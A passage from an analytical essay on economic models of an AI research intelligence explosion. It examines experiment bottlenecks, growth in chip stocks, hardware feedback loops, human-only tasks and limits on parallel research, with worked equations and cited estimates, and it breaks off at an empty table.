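Suppose first that ideas for making experiments cheaper get harder to find quickly, with φ_exp = 0.2. Experiments are then the slower input and effort equals A_exp, so dA_exp/dt = A_exp^(0.2 + 0.6) = A_exp^0.8. The solution is A_exp = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which is finite at every date. Cognitive efficiency does better, because the same effort is working on an easier problem. It follows

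A_cog = [0.5 + 0.5(1 + 0.2t)^4]^2.5

but this too never becomes infinite. In the long run it grows roughly as the tenth power of time.

If φ_exp is 0.5 instead, experiments are still the slower input, but their efficiency follows dA_exp/dt = A_exp^1.1, which gives A_exp = 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10. Both efficiencies go to infinity at t = 10. The threshold between the two outcomes is φ_exp = 0.4, where A_exp grows exponentially.

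| Time | A_cog with fixed experiments | A_exp when φ_exp = 0.2 | A_cog when φ_exp = 0.2 | A_exp when φ_exp = 0.5 | A_cog when φ_exp = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 211 | 1,024 | 3,400 |
| 8 | 36 | 119 | 2,600 | 9.8 million | 313 million |
| 10 | 56 | 243 | 10,800 | infinite | infinite |

If efficiency initially triples every year, t = 10 is about nine years away, and early data could mislead an observer for much of that time. Even with φ_exp = 0.2, the growth rate of A_cog rises at first. It peaks at 14 percent above its starting value and stays above the starting value until t = 4.2, or nearly four years. An observer who tracked only the cost of AI labor would see a real acceleration, even though this path does not end in an explosion. At t = 1, the growth rate is 12 percent above its starting value on this path and 21 percent above it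 on the path that blows up.

Weaker complementarity makes the temporary acceleration last longer. With φ_exp = 0.2, ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, the growth rate of A_cog keeps rising until it reaches about 1.7 times its starting value. By then, cognitive efficiency has improved around 8,500-fold, and labor has outgrown experiments about 40-fold. The long-run result is the same as with perfect complements because the smaller r is still 0.75, but far more progress occurs before the shortage of experiments ends the acceleration.

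### Moving chips and changing research priorities

A laboratory short of experiments would presumably move chips from its AI researchers to experiments, but this would speed up research only by a limited factor. In the example, experiments start with half of the chips that the two uses share, so giving them nearly all of the chips would at most double effort. With λ = 0.6, research would be at most 1.5 times as fast. When φ_exp is 0.5, the blow-up might move from t = 10 to t = 6.6 at the earliest. When φ_exp is 0.2, A_exp could grow about as fast as (1 + 0.3t)^5, which still never becomes infinite.

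This is because K_res and K_inf multiply the efficiencies in the proof, so changing them changes the constant in front of u^q but not q. Even if the laboratory continuously adjusted the split as cognitive efficiency pulled ahead, experiments could never get more than all of the chips, so the extra factor would stay bounded. Taking chips from customers or final training runs has the same limitation. It could produce a large one-time jump if experiments started with only a small share, and that jump might matter a great deal in practice.

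The two equations also assume that the whole research effort improves both efficiencies. Some discoveries do help with both, but a laboratory has to divide its effort between making experiments more efficient and making AI labor more efficient. If it splits its effort equally, both equations slow down by a factor of 2^0.6, and the blow-up moves from t = 10 to about t = 15. A different split could make it happen sooner. No split can produce a blow-up when r_exp is below 1 and the inputs are complements, because even the laboratory's full effort would not improve experiments fast enough.

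Constants can also make it hard to tell which input is slower in the long run. An efficiency with a large constant in front of its equation and a low φ improves quickly at first but falls behind later. Experimental efficiency might therefore be improving faster than the efficiency of AI labor today, and experiments could still become the bottleneck. Comparing this year's growth rates is not enough to rule that out, so a measurement of r_exp has to show how quickly further gains become harder.

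### Different exponents, limits and delays

Whitfill assumed the same λ for both efficiencies to keep the problem manageable. The values may well differ, since work on training efficiency and work on inference efficiency can involve different amounts of duplicated effort. With separate exponents λ_cog and λ_exp, Davidson's short statement still holds for complements, as long as each sum uses its own λ.

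Effort can't exceed a fixed multiple of the smaller input, so A_cog can't grow faster than a constant times A_cog^(φ_cog + λ_cog), and the same holds for A_exp with its own exponents. If φ + λ is 1 or less for either input, that input can't become infinite in finite time, so effort can't either (leaving aside values of φ above 1). If both sums are above 1, the smaller input at any moment grows at least as fast as on some path that reaches infinity in finite time.

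Whitfill's longer version does not carry over in the same way, because it identifies the slower input by comparing φ_cog with φ_exp. Suppose φ_cog = 0.6 and λ_cog = 0.3, while φ_exp = 0.5 and λ_exp = 0.6. Going by φ alone, experiments would be the slower input, and φ_exp + λ_exp = 1.1 would suggest an explosion. But cognitive labor is the bottleneck despite its higher φ, and there is no explosion because φ_cog + λ_cog is only 0.9.

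A more serious problem is that the model lets both efficiencies grow without limit. An experiment that trains a network needs at least some computing, so A_exp must have a maximum, although nobody knows how far away it is. Once A_exp reaches it, the supply of experiments is fixed again, and so is the ceiling on effort. In the example with φ_exp = 0.5, if the maximum is 100 times the starting efficiency, experiments stop improving at t = 3.7, when the percentage growth rate of A_cog has not quite doubled. If the maximum is a million times the starting efficiency, the growth rate rises to about five times its initial value before it starts to decline. A model can therefore comfortably satisfy the blow-up condition and still produce only a moderate acceleration before A_exp reaches its maximum.

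These equations also assume that each improvement takes effect instantly. In reality, researchers have to find it, test it and often train a new model before it can help them find the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether the time needed to train new systems could become a bottleneck. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time" and considers it a pivotal but neglected parameter. He argues that reaching infinity in a finite time is harder than recent models inspired by economics suggest.

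The delay can prevent a blow-up, even at p = 1.1. If each round of improvement takes a fixed time and uses the efficiency available at its start, efficiency is finite after any number of rounds, so it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth is still very fast, because once A is large enough, each round multiplies the logarithm of A by about 1.1, and the number of digits in A grows exponentially. A laboratory could shorten its rounds as its researchers become faster, but a blow-up would require the rounds to become arbitrarily short.

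### Double-exponential growth

The two-equation model can produce the same kind of growth without any delay. Whitfill mentions the case φ_cog = 1 and φ_exp + λ = 1, in which cognitive efficiency grows double-exponentially but doesn't become infinite in finite time. Ord thinks growth of this kind has received too little attention.

With φ_cog = 1, the equation dA_cog/du = A_cog gives A_cog = e^u. With φ_exp = 1 − λ, β_exp equals λ, so A_exp^λ = 1 + λu. Under perfect complements, effort equals A_exp and the equation for u becomes du/dt = 1 + λu. Its solution is u = (e^(λt) − 1)/λ, which means that A_exp = e^t and

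A_cog = e^((e^(λt) − 1)/λ)

Experimental efficiency grows exponentially, and cognitive efficiency grows double-exponentially. With λ = 0.6, A_exp is 55 at t = 4 and A_cog is about 18 million. A path following dA/dt = A^1.2 has reached only 3,125 by then, although it becomes infinite at t = 5. Over any period that people would care about, double-exponential growth could easily be more dramatic.

Most of this labor would do little for AI research, because effort is limited to A_exp and grows only exponentially. The surplus would be available for other work. The case also depends on an exact value of φ_exp. If φ_exp is slightly higher, both efficiencies reach infinity in finite time, and if it is slightly lower, A_cog still grows faster than exponentially but no longer double-exponentially. The assumption that φ_cog = 1 is already optimistic, since it means that ideas for making AI labor more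 efficient don't get harder to find.

### When experiments have to keep up with the frontier

Everything in the two-equation model depends on cheaper experiments being more numerous experiments. That follows if a test that was informative last year is equally informative this year, but not if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu have a second version of their model for this case, in which the number of experiments is:

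E = x × K_res / K_tra

K_tra is the compute used to train the frontier model, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If research and training compute are equal and only full-size tests are informative, the laboratory can run one experiment. If tests a thousandth of that size are good enough, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 1,000 experiments.

Whitfill and Wu explain that the formula contains no efficiency term because better algorithms raise effective research compute and effective training compute in the same proportion. Efficiency, A, therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. When efficiency doubles, the research chips can run twice as many tests of last year's size. But the training chips can also produce a frontier model that is twice as large in effective terms, so the tests have to double in size to match it,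 and the number of tests stays the same.

With the chips and their allocation fixed, E is then constant, and the conditions for a fixed supply of experiments apply again. Under complementarity, growth blows up only if φ_cog is above 1, however fast A_exp improves. Whitfill told Davidson that his argument therefore works for an experiment input measured in compute, but not for one measured in near-frontier experiments. Experimental efficiency still rises in this version of the model, but the growing compute needs of near-frontier experiments offset all the gains.

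One way to avoid the cancellation is to extrapolate better. Whitfill and Wu treat x as a constant, as it would be if AI systems were no better at extrapolating than people. A constant x doesn't affect the conditions. But if AI researchers learn to predict large models' behavior from ever smaller ones, x rises and can take the place of A_exp in the two-equation model. The condition for complements would then apply to x, whose φ might be quite different. Like experimental efficiency, x presumably has an upper limit.

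The other way is to stop enlarging the frontier model. Whitfill suggests in a footnote that a laboratory could perhaps do this, since it doesn't have to train larger models, though he says he needs to think more about it. Davidson agrees that a laboratory could train models of a fixed capability with less and less compute, at least for a while. If efficiency rises a hundredfold, a model of today's capability needs a hundredth of the chips, and the same research compute can run a hundred times as many tests of it. Efficiency then appears only in the numerator of E, and the two-equation model applies again.

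The value of r_exp determines how strictly the laboratory has to freeze the frontier. Suppose the effective size of a useful experiment grows as A_exp^κ, where κ = 0 is a complete freeze and κ = 1 fully cancels the efficiency gain. The number of experiments then grows as A_exp^(1−κ), and if the inputs are complements, the condition on experiments becomes (1 − κ) r_exp > 1. In the example with r_exp = 1.2, κ has to be below one sixth, so the frontier can grow by a factor of only about 2.2 while experiments become a hundred times as efficient. A higher r_exp allows more growth, but even at r_exp = 2 the frontier would have to grow less than tenfold over the same hundredfold gain.

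One drawback of a freeze is that each model's capability would stay the same while the number of AI researchers and experiments exploded. Davidson accepts this and suggests that the laboratory could later use its enormous workforce to develop superintelligence quickly, or train its very efficient algorithms with far more compute. But scaling up the training would bring back the problem the freeze was meant to avoid. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms that work well for a model like GPT-2 may be bad for one like GPT-4. The laboratory would have to run large experiments to find out which of its gains carried over, and by then competitors that had kept enlarging their models might already be selling something better.

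## When the stock of chips also grows

Holding the stock of chips fixed isolates the effect of better software, but leading laboratories add chips every year. How this affects the long-run result depends on why the stock grows. If it grows for reasons unrelated to AI progress, research speeds up but the condition for blow-up stays the same. If AI progress itself leads to more chips, experiments increase the compute available for later experiments through added chips as well as better software.

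### Chips that arrive at a steady rate

Let the stock K grow exponentially at rate g_K, with a constant fraction of it going to experiments. Suppose also that labor and experiments are complements and that experiments are the slower input, so effort follows A_exp × K. Leaving out constants, the growth rate of experimental efficiency is then:

(dA_exp/dt)/A_exp = K^λ / A_exp^(β_exp − λ)

When r_exp is below 1, β_exp is larger than λ, so more chips raise this growth rate while a higher A_exp lowers it. The rate settles where the two effects cancel:

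growth rate of A_exp = λ g_K / (β_exp − λ)

With λ = 0.6 and β_exp = 0.8, this is three times g_K, so A_exp doubles three times each time the stock of chips doubles. Tracing the effects of one doubling of chips gives the same answer. Since r_exp is 0.75, twice as many chips eventually bring 0.75 doublings of efficiency. The higher efficiency allows more experiments, which bring another 0.75 × 0.75 doublings, and so on. The series adds up to r_exp/(1 − r_exp), which is 3. The sum would be 1 if r_exp were 0.5 and 9 if r_exp were 0.9.

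This growth is exponential and does not become infinite in finite time, because K is finite at every date and A_exp enters its own equation with a power of only 0.8. Cognitive efficiency also grows exponentially, and with φ_cog = 0.6 its growth rate settles at six times g_K. If r_exp is exactly 1, the growth rate of A_exp keeps rising in proportion to K^λ, so steady growth in the stock of chips makes progress double-exponential instead of exponential.

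Even without a blow-up, the extra chips make an enormous difference. The table shows A_exp for the same λ and β_exp when efficiency initially triples every year.

| Year | A_exp, fixed chips | A_exp, chips double yearly | A_exp, chips triple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 13 | 66 | 275 |
| 5 | 41 | 2,300 | 84,000 |

In the last column, efficiency eventually improves 27-fold a year, far faster than anything on record. Epoch's researchers found that experimental compute and software efficiency had grown about equally fast. If experiments had been the only limit, and progress had already settled at its long-run rate, equal growth would imply an r_exp of about 0.5. This inference is rough because people did the research, and a shortage of people may have limited progress more than experiments did.

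The calculation also assumes that more chips mean more useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, new chips add no experiments if research compute and training compute grow at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental, inference and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, so a laboratory can add chips quickly and still have too few for one of these uses.

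### How fast the stock is growing now

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

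If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the whole stock will come to grow at about the same rate. With r_exp = 0.75, experimental efficiency would then eventually improve about 16-fold a year.

New chips may also widen the gap between labor and experiments. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. If AIs doing research use hardware much as today's agents do, and experiments depend more on raw computing power, the supply of AI labor is growing faster than the supply of experiments, even without better software.

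A single laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year, whereas the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could hardly grow faster than chip production.

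Customers compete with researchers for chips. A May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A laboratory that serves this demand may expand its research compute more slowly than its total compute.

### Power, memory and money

Data centers need electricity, and the queue for grid connections has grown quickly. Forss (2026) reports in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that applications in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts, though he considers announced demand a poor guide to durable investment.

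Sites under construction are better evidence. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 gigawatts under construction, including more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage and due in 2027. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells such data and has its own forecast to defend, but an investor they argue against still expected about 25 gigawatts in 2027. The brokerage Nomura forecast 32 gigawatts of new AI capacity, according to The Tribune's *AI chip demand stays strong, but component shortages emerge as next challenge*. Power and buildings therefore seem unlikely to stop the growth in 2027.

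Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors think the shortage could move to chips instead. AI chips need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, and Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts who expect supply to meet only about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027. Most of the new plants will not open until 2027 or 2028, and the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix has more than half of this market, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Supply can keep growing even while it falls short of demand, and g_K depends on how fast supply grows.

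Money may be the hardest limit to avoid. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth in compute would require spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. After four doublings, spending would be around 15 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up the economy.

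Even if spending stopped growing, the stock of computing power would keep growing. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the stock would eventually grow at about that rate. In the example with r_exp = 0.75, experimental efficiency would still more than double every year.

### When AI progress brings more chips

Some of today's chip growth comes from AI progress, because better models earn revenue that pays for chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google.

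Let h be the number of times the stock of chips eventually doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, just as r counts the doublings of efficiency. Effective experiments are A_exp × K, so doublings of efficiency and doublings of chips add together. When labor and experiments are complements, growth now blows up if r_exp + h and r_cog + h are both above 1. With r_exp = 0.75, h has to exceed 0.25. The loop calculation gives the same threshold, since one doubling of chips leads to four doublings of effective experiments, and each of those has to lead to more than a quarter of a doubling of chips.

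Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, examine where such a response could come from. They model an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Better software and better chips increase the supply of AI workers. These workers improve software, chips and technology in general, and help produce ordinary goods and services. The economy then invests part of its larger output in more chips.

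The simplest network has two sectors, software (S) and hardware quality (H), and no growth in research staff. Let θ_S be the percentage by which software research speeds up when hardware improves by one percent, and θ_H the reverse. (Davidson and his co-authors write these spillovers as φ, but θ keeps them apart from the idea exponent.) Growth blows up if:

β_S β_H < θ_S θ_H

To see why, suppose hardware improves by one percent. In the long run this raises software by θ_S/β_S percent, and the better software then raises hardware by θ_H/β_H times that percentage. If the product of the two fractions is above 1, the resulting hardware gain is larger than the original one percent. With β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, spillovers of 0.5 in both directions are enough, even though neither field would accelerate alone, because the product of the spillovers (0.25) is greater than the product of the βs (0.2).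 Spillovers of 0.4 are too small because their product is only 0.16.

### The condition for the whole economy

In the full model, AI does a share f of the tasks in each sector and people do the rest. Tasks combine with an elasticity of 1, so a one percent rise in AI labor raises a sector's effort by f percent. A stripped-down version treats AI labor as the product of software, hardware quality and the amount invested in chips, and assumes that this investment grows with output. Growth is then explosive if:

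f × [1/β_S + 1/β_H + 1 + 1/(s β_Y)] > 1

The first two terms are the gains in software and hardware. The 1 is AI's direct contribution to output, which pays for chips. The last term is the contribution of general research, where β_Y is the value of β for the economy as a whole and s is labor's share of income. Dividing by s accounts for the ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, that a more productive economy accumulates.

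Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors set β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the economy, based on historical studies of research. With λ = 1, the returns to research are 1, 5 and about one third. If labor's share is 0.6, the expression in brackets is about 7.5, and f must exceed 13 percent. This matches the threshold that *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives for equal automation of every sector.

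| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Strength of the feedback | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1.0 × f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5.0 × f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6.0 × f | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.5 × f | 13% |

Most of the feedback comes from hardware. In the stripped-down version, automating a task in hardware research contributes five times as much as automating one in producing goods and services. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten. The threshold is therefore sensitive to β_H. If β_H were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the figure in the last row would be 22 percent, and without any hardware feedback it would be 39 percent.

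Automation also raises growth substantially before the threshold. Each round of feedback adds to the next, so further automation has a larger effect as the threshold approaches. Davidson and his co-authors calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double output's long-run growth rate. Just past the 13 percent threshold, however, output may still take many decades to diverge to infinity.

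In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. The table's numbers help explain this. Software alone brings the strength of the feedback to 1, which is the boundary, and the other sectors add about 0.33, of which hardware provides 0.25. Better chips therefore supply most of the margin above the boundary, even though the scenario is mostly about software. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return to software research are all above 1, which would put software alone past the boundary if labor were the only input to research.

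### What changes when tasks are complements

These thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which means that enough AI labor can make up for slow progress in the tasks that only people can do. If tasks are complements instead, the effect of AI labor on output shrinks as AI labor becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI. They find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

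We can work out how fast that is from the CES function. For AI labor to keep the same influence on output, the ratio of automated to human-only tasks, f/(1 − f), has to grow in proportion to (AI labor/human labor)^(1−σ_T), where σ_T is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table starts from 13 percent automation and equal amounts of labor in every task.

| Growth of AI labor relative to human labor | Share automated at σ_T = 0.9 | Share automated at σ_T = 0.5 |
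|---|---|---|
| none | 13% | 13% |
| 100-fold | 19% | 60% |
| 10,000-fold | 27% | 94% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 37% | 99.3% |

The requirement is mild at σ_T = 0.9, but at σ_T = 0.5 AI has to take over nearly every task. A steady pace of automation is also not enough, because AI labor grows ever faster on the way to a blow-up. If the ratio of automated to human-only tasks doubles every year and σ_T is 0.5, AI labor can quadruple every year without losing influence, but any faster growth reduces its influence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also treats research tasks as complements, and in its model the human-only share of tasks shrinks as technology improves.

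So the 13 percent threshold applies to an economy without bottlenecks. With strong complementarity, 13 percent automation might raise growth for a while, but it could not sustain an explosion unless the automated share kept rising quickly toward 100 percent.

### How long factories take to build

The most obvious objection to the hardware loop is that chip plants and power stations take years to build. Forss points out that a chip plant must be built, equipped and qualified before it can produce anything. The stripped-down condition leaves out construction time, and Davidson and colleagues themselves list physical constraints on building compute among the factors that will affect how fast explosive growth arrives.

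A delay in building capacity postpones the feedback but doesn't remove it. Suppose new capacity takes three years to build and the stock now grows 2.5-fold a year, or about four doublings in three years. Suppose also that r_exp = 0.75 and h = 0.5, which is well above the blow-up threshold. Each doubling of chips then eventually leads to two more. For the first three years, the growth rate stays the same, because companies had already planned the chips that arrive. In the next three years, the stock doubles eight times, which is a 256-fold increase, or about 6.3-fold a year. Limits on land, power or money would probably reduce h long before a third round.

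One faster way for a laboratory to get computing power is to take it from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If its AI researchers were valuable enough, OpenAI could in principle rent several times as much without waiting for new plants. With r_exp = 0.75, an eightfold increase would eventually make experiments 512 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. But this can happen only once, and other buyers would bid up the price.

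Another possibility is better chip designs, which existing plants can produce. AI labor could do much of the thinking, but engineers would still have to manufacture and test the designs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, and chip manufacturing is one of them. The value of 0.2 for β_H comes from decades of steady progress, so it is weak evidence of how soon better chips would follow if research effort rose a thousandfold within a year. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes could hold back progress.

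The objection is therefore strongest against a fast explosion. If software progress accelerates over months, the chips that AI helps to design or pay for will mostly arrive too late to matter, and g_K will be close to the growth rate implied by the orders companies have already placed. If the acceleration takes a decade, there is time for several rounds of construction, and a laboratory whose r_exp is below 1 could still reach an explosive path.

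## Human-only tasks and coordination as the slower input

In the model with separate efficiencies for AI labor and experiments, AI already does all the cognitive work, and any number of AI researchers can work in parallel. Two models from 2026 each drop one of these assumptions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, people still have to do part of the research. In Trammell's model, a laboratory can use only a limited number of researchers at once. Research effort still grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input, but that input may now be something other than experiments.

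### Research that AI can only partly do

Tadepalli treats AI research as a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, which corresponds to A_cog, is the output per unit of inference compute on the tasks AI can do. If a model that can already write code starts to write better code with the same compute, that counts as an efficiency gain. Capability rises only when AI takes on a task that people had to do before.

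Models that add up all researchers in a single unit don't account for research tasks being complements. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the best person in the field, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

With H again for human labor and σ_T for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, two ceilings apply to research effort. It can't exceed the total supply of labor, H + A_cog × K_inf. It also can't exceed what people would allow if AI labor were unlimited:

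H / (human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ_T))

When the human-only share halves, people can give each remaining task twice as much attention, and fewer slow tasks hold up the rest. Together, these effects raise this ceiling about sixfold at σ_T = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. The table shows research effort at that elasticity as a multiple of what the people would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor 10 times human labor | AI labor 1,000 times human labor | Unlimited AI labor |
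|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labor raises research effort by only about a third. If AI labor is ten times human labor, raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 90 to 99 percent adds almost nothing, because the laboratory would be spreading the same AI labor over more tasks. People would then do better to go back to some of the work that AI can do.

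### Why an explosion needs both returns above 1

In this model, A is the general level of AI technology, and it grows according to the idea production equation, (dA/dt)/A = F^λ/A^β. When A rises by one percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the human-only share shrinks by μ percent. In the long run, the ceiling from total labor therefore rises by η percent and the ceiling from human-only tasks by μ/(1 − σ_T) percent, and effort rises only as fast as the slower of the two.

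Percentage growth can therefore keep rising only if λη and λμ/(1 − σ_T) are both larger than β. Dividing by β gives two returns, which both have to exceed 1:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ_T)β)

The efficiency return, r_E, is the same quantity as r_cog. The capability return, r_C, is its counterpart for the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. If both are above 1, A becomes infinite in finite time.

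When only r_E is above 1, AI labor becomes abundant, but the tasks left to people shrink too slowly, so the laboratory spends more and more of its time waiting for people to finish them. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When only r_C is above 1, AI can soon do nearly every task, but the chips can't support enough additional AI researchers. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, much as it would in a laboratory whose human staff hardly grows.

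The human-only share approaches zero in this model but never reaches it. Tadepalli therefore considers the model unsuited to fully automated research. If AI took over the last human-only task, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving the efficiency condition.

### How close the two returns are to 1

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. But if research effort and technology both grew steadily over a past period, each return is a ratio of growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, measured as logarithms, is 1.07.

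To allow for uncertainty, he drew the model's six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence.

| Return | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, r_E | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability, r_C | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both returns are above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Only efficiency falls short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws.

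The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24 percent, and interactions between the inputs account for the rest. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The estimate of efficiency progress depends on which evidence one trusts. Half of the weight goes to the decline in the computing that open-weight models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Three estimates from model training share the other half. Two are close to the baseline, but the third counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale and puts the gain at about 9 percent a year. Used alone, the third estimate would put r_E at about 0.1. Dropping it and splitting its weight between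 the other two training estimates would raise r_E to about 1.24. The low estimate is still relevant because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to obtain gains that come only with larger scale.

Tadepalli infers that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency gains before capability gains. At the baseline, reducing the efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough. But a regulator who did not know whether the return was 0.5 or 2.5 would have difficulty choosing the right limit.

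### Using task lengths to measure automation

There is no complete public list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

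We can estimate the automated share from a model's time horizon by assuming that a task's length fully determines its difficulty, so that the model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. If we also weight each task by the hours it takes, the human-only share is the fraction of working hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon. Among the METR tasks whose length comes from timed human attempts, those longer than four hours make up 74 percent of the hours and those longer than eight make up 37 percent.

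Tadepalli assumes that this fraction follows a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of the horizon removes the same percentage of what is left, and he estimates that percentage at 60. He attributes 46 percent of horizon growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which stays fixed in a software-only explosion. At these rates, better software alone would automate about 69 percent of the remaining human-only work each year.

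Each step in this calculation is open to doubt. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and require little outside context, while much research differs in all three respects. The Pareto estimate rests on 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, whereas researchers may spend months on a project. A model that succeeds at a task half the time also hasn't fully taken over that task. Tadepalli replies that the chosen success rate affects only the level of the horizon, because horizons at 50 and 80 percent success have grown equally fast.

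The capability condition still holds under some of these errors. If the other inputs stay at their baselines, r_C is about 1.4 with either the lowest Pareto estimate or perfectly complementary tasks, but about 0.5 with both. Nobody has estimated σ_T for AI research, and Tadepalli takes his value from a model of the whole economy.

### Why 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion

Tadepalli warns against reading his 49 percent as a probability. It is the share of draws from ranges he chose, and the data come from a period when laboratories were adding both staff and chips. His model also leaves out experiments, so the 49 percent doesn't apply to a laboratory that needs them.

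Including experiments in the estimates would add a condition on experiments and lower the measured return on efficiency, r_E. Past efficiency gains came from more experiments as well as more staff, so attributing all the gains to staff makes research look too productive. Ho and Whitfill's measure of research input gives computing about two-thirds of the weight and grows about 3.2-fold a year. Using it in place of staff growth lowers r_E from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli uses 3.2-fold a year as the upper end of his range for input growth, so some of his draws already come close to that rate.

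He also leaves out the effect of AI choosing better research directions than any person could, which could make an explosion more likely. He would count such AI only as more efficient at the task, as if the laboratory had more ordinary researchers doing it.

### How many researchers can work at once

The parallel-effort exponent λ allows for duplicated work but sets no limit on the speed of research. With λ = 0.6, the equation implies that a laboratory could work a thousand times faster with 100,000 times the effort. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds.

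He therefore adds an input he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing research into parts, doing them at the same time and combining the results. Whichever is scarcer, this technology or raw inputs such as researchers and chips, limits research effort. An accurate simulator of the factory would count because engineers could test many changes on it at once. So would software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

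Trammell describes two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments in parallel, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

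New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything that existing copies know, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell thinks the move from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together. However, today's copies also share the same biases, which he considers a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

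If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual conditions for an explosion apply. If it improves more slowly but still fast enough for growth to accelerate, an explosion occurs later. If it can support only exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

An extension of the earlier equation illustrates these cases. Suppose raw inputs grow in proportion to A, and the most effort a laboratory can use grows as A^π. If both start at 1 and φ = λ = 0.6, the exponent p is 0.6 + 0.6π for any π up to 1.

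| π | p | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
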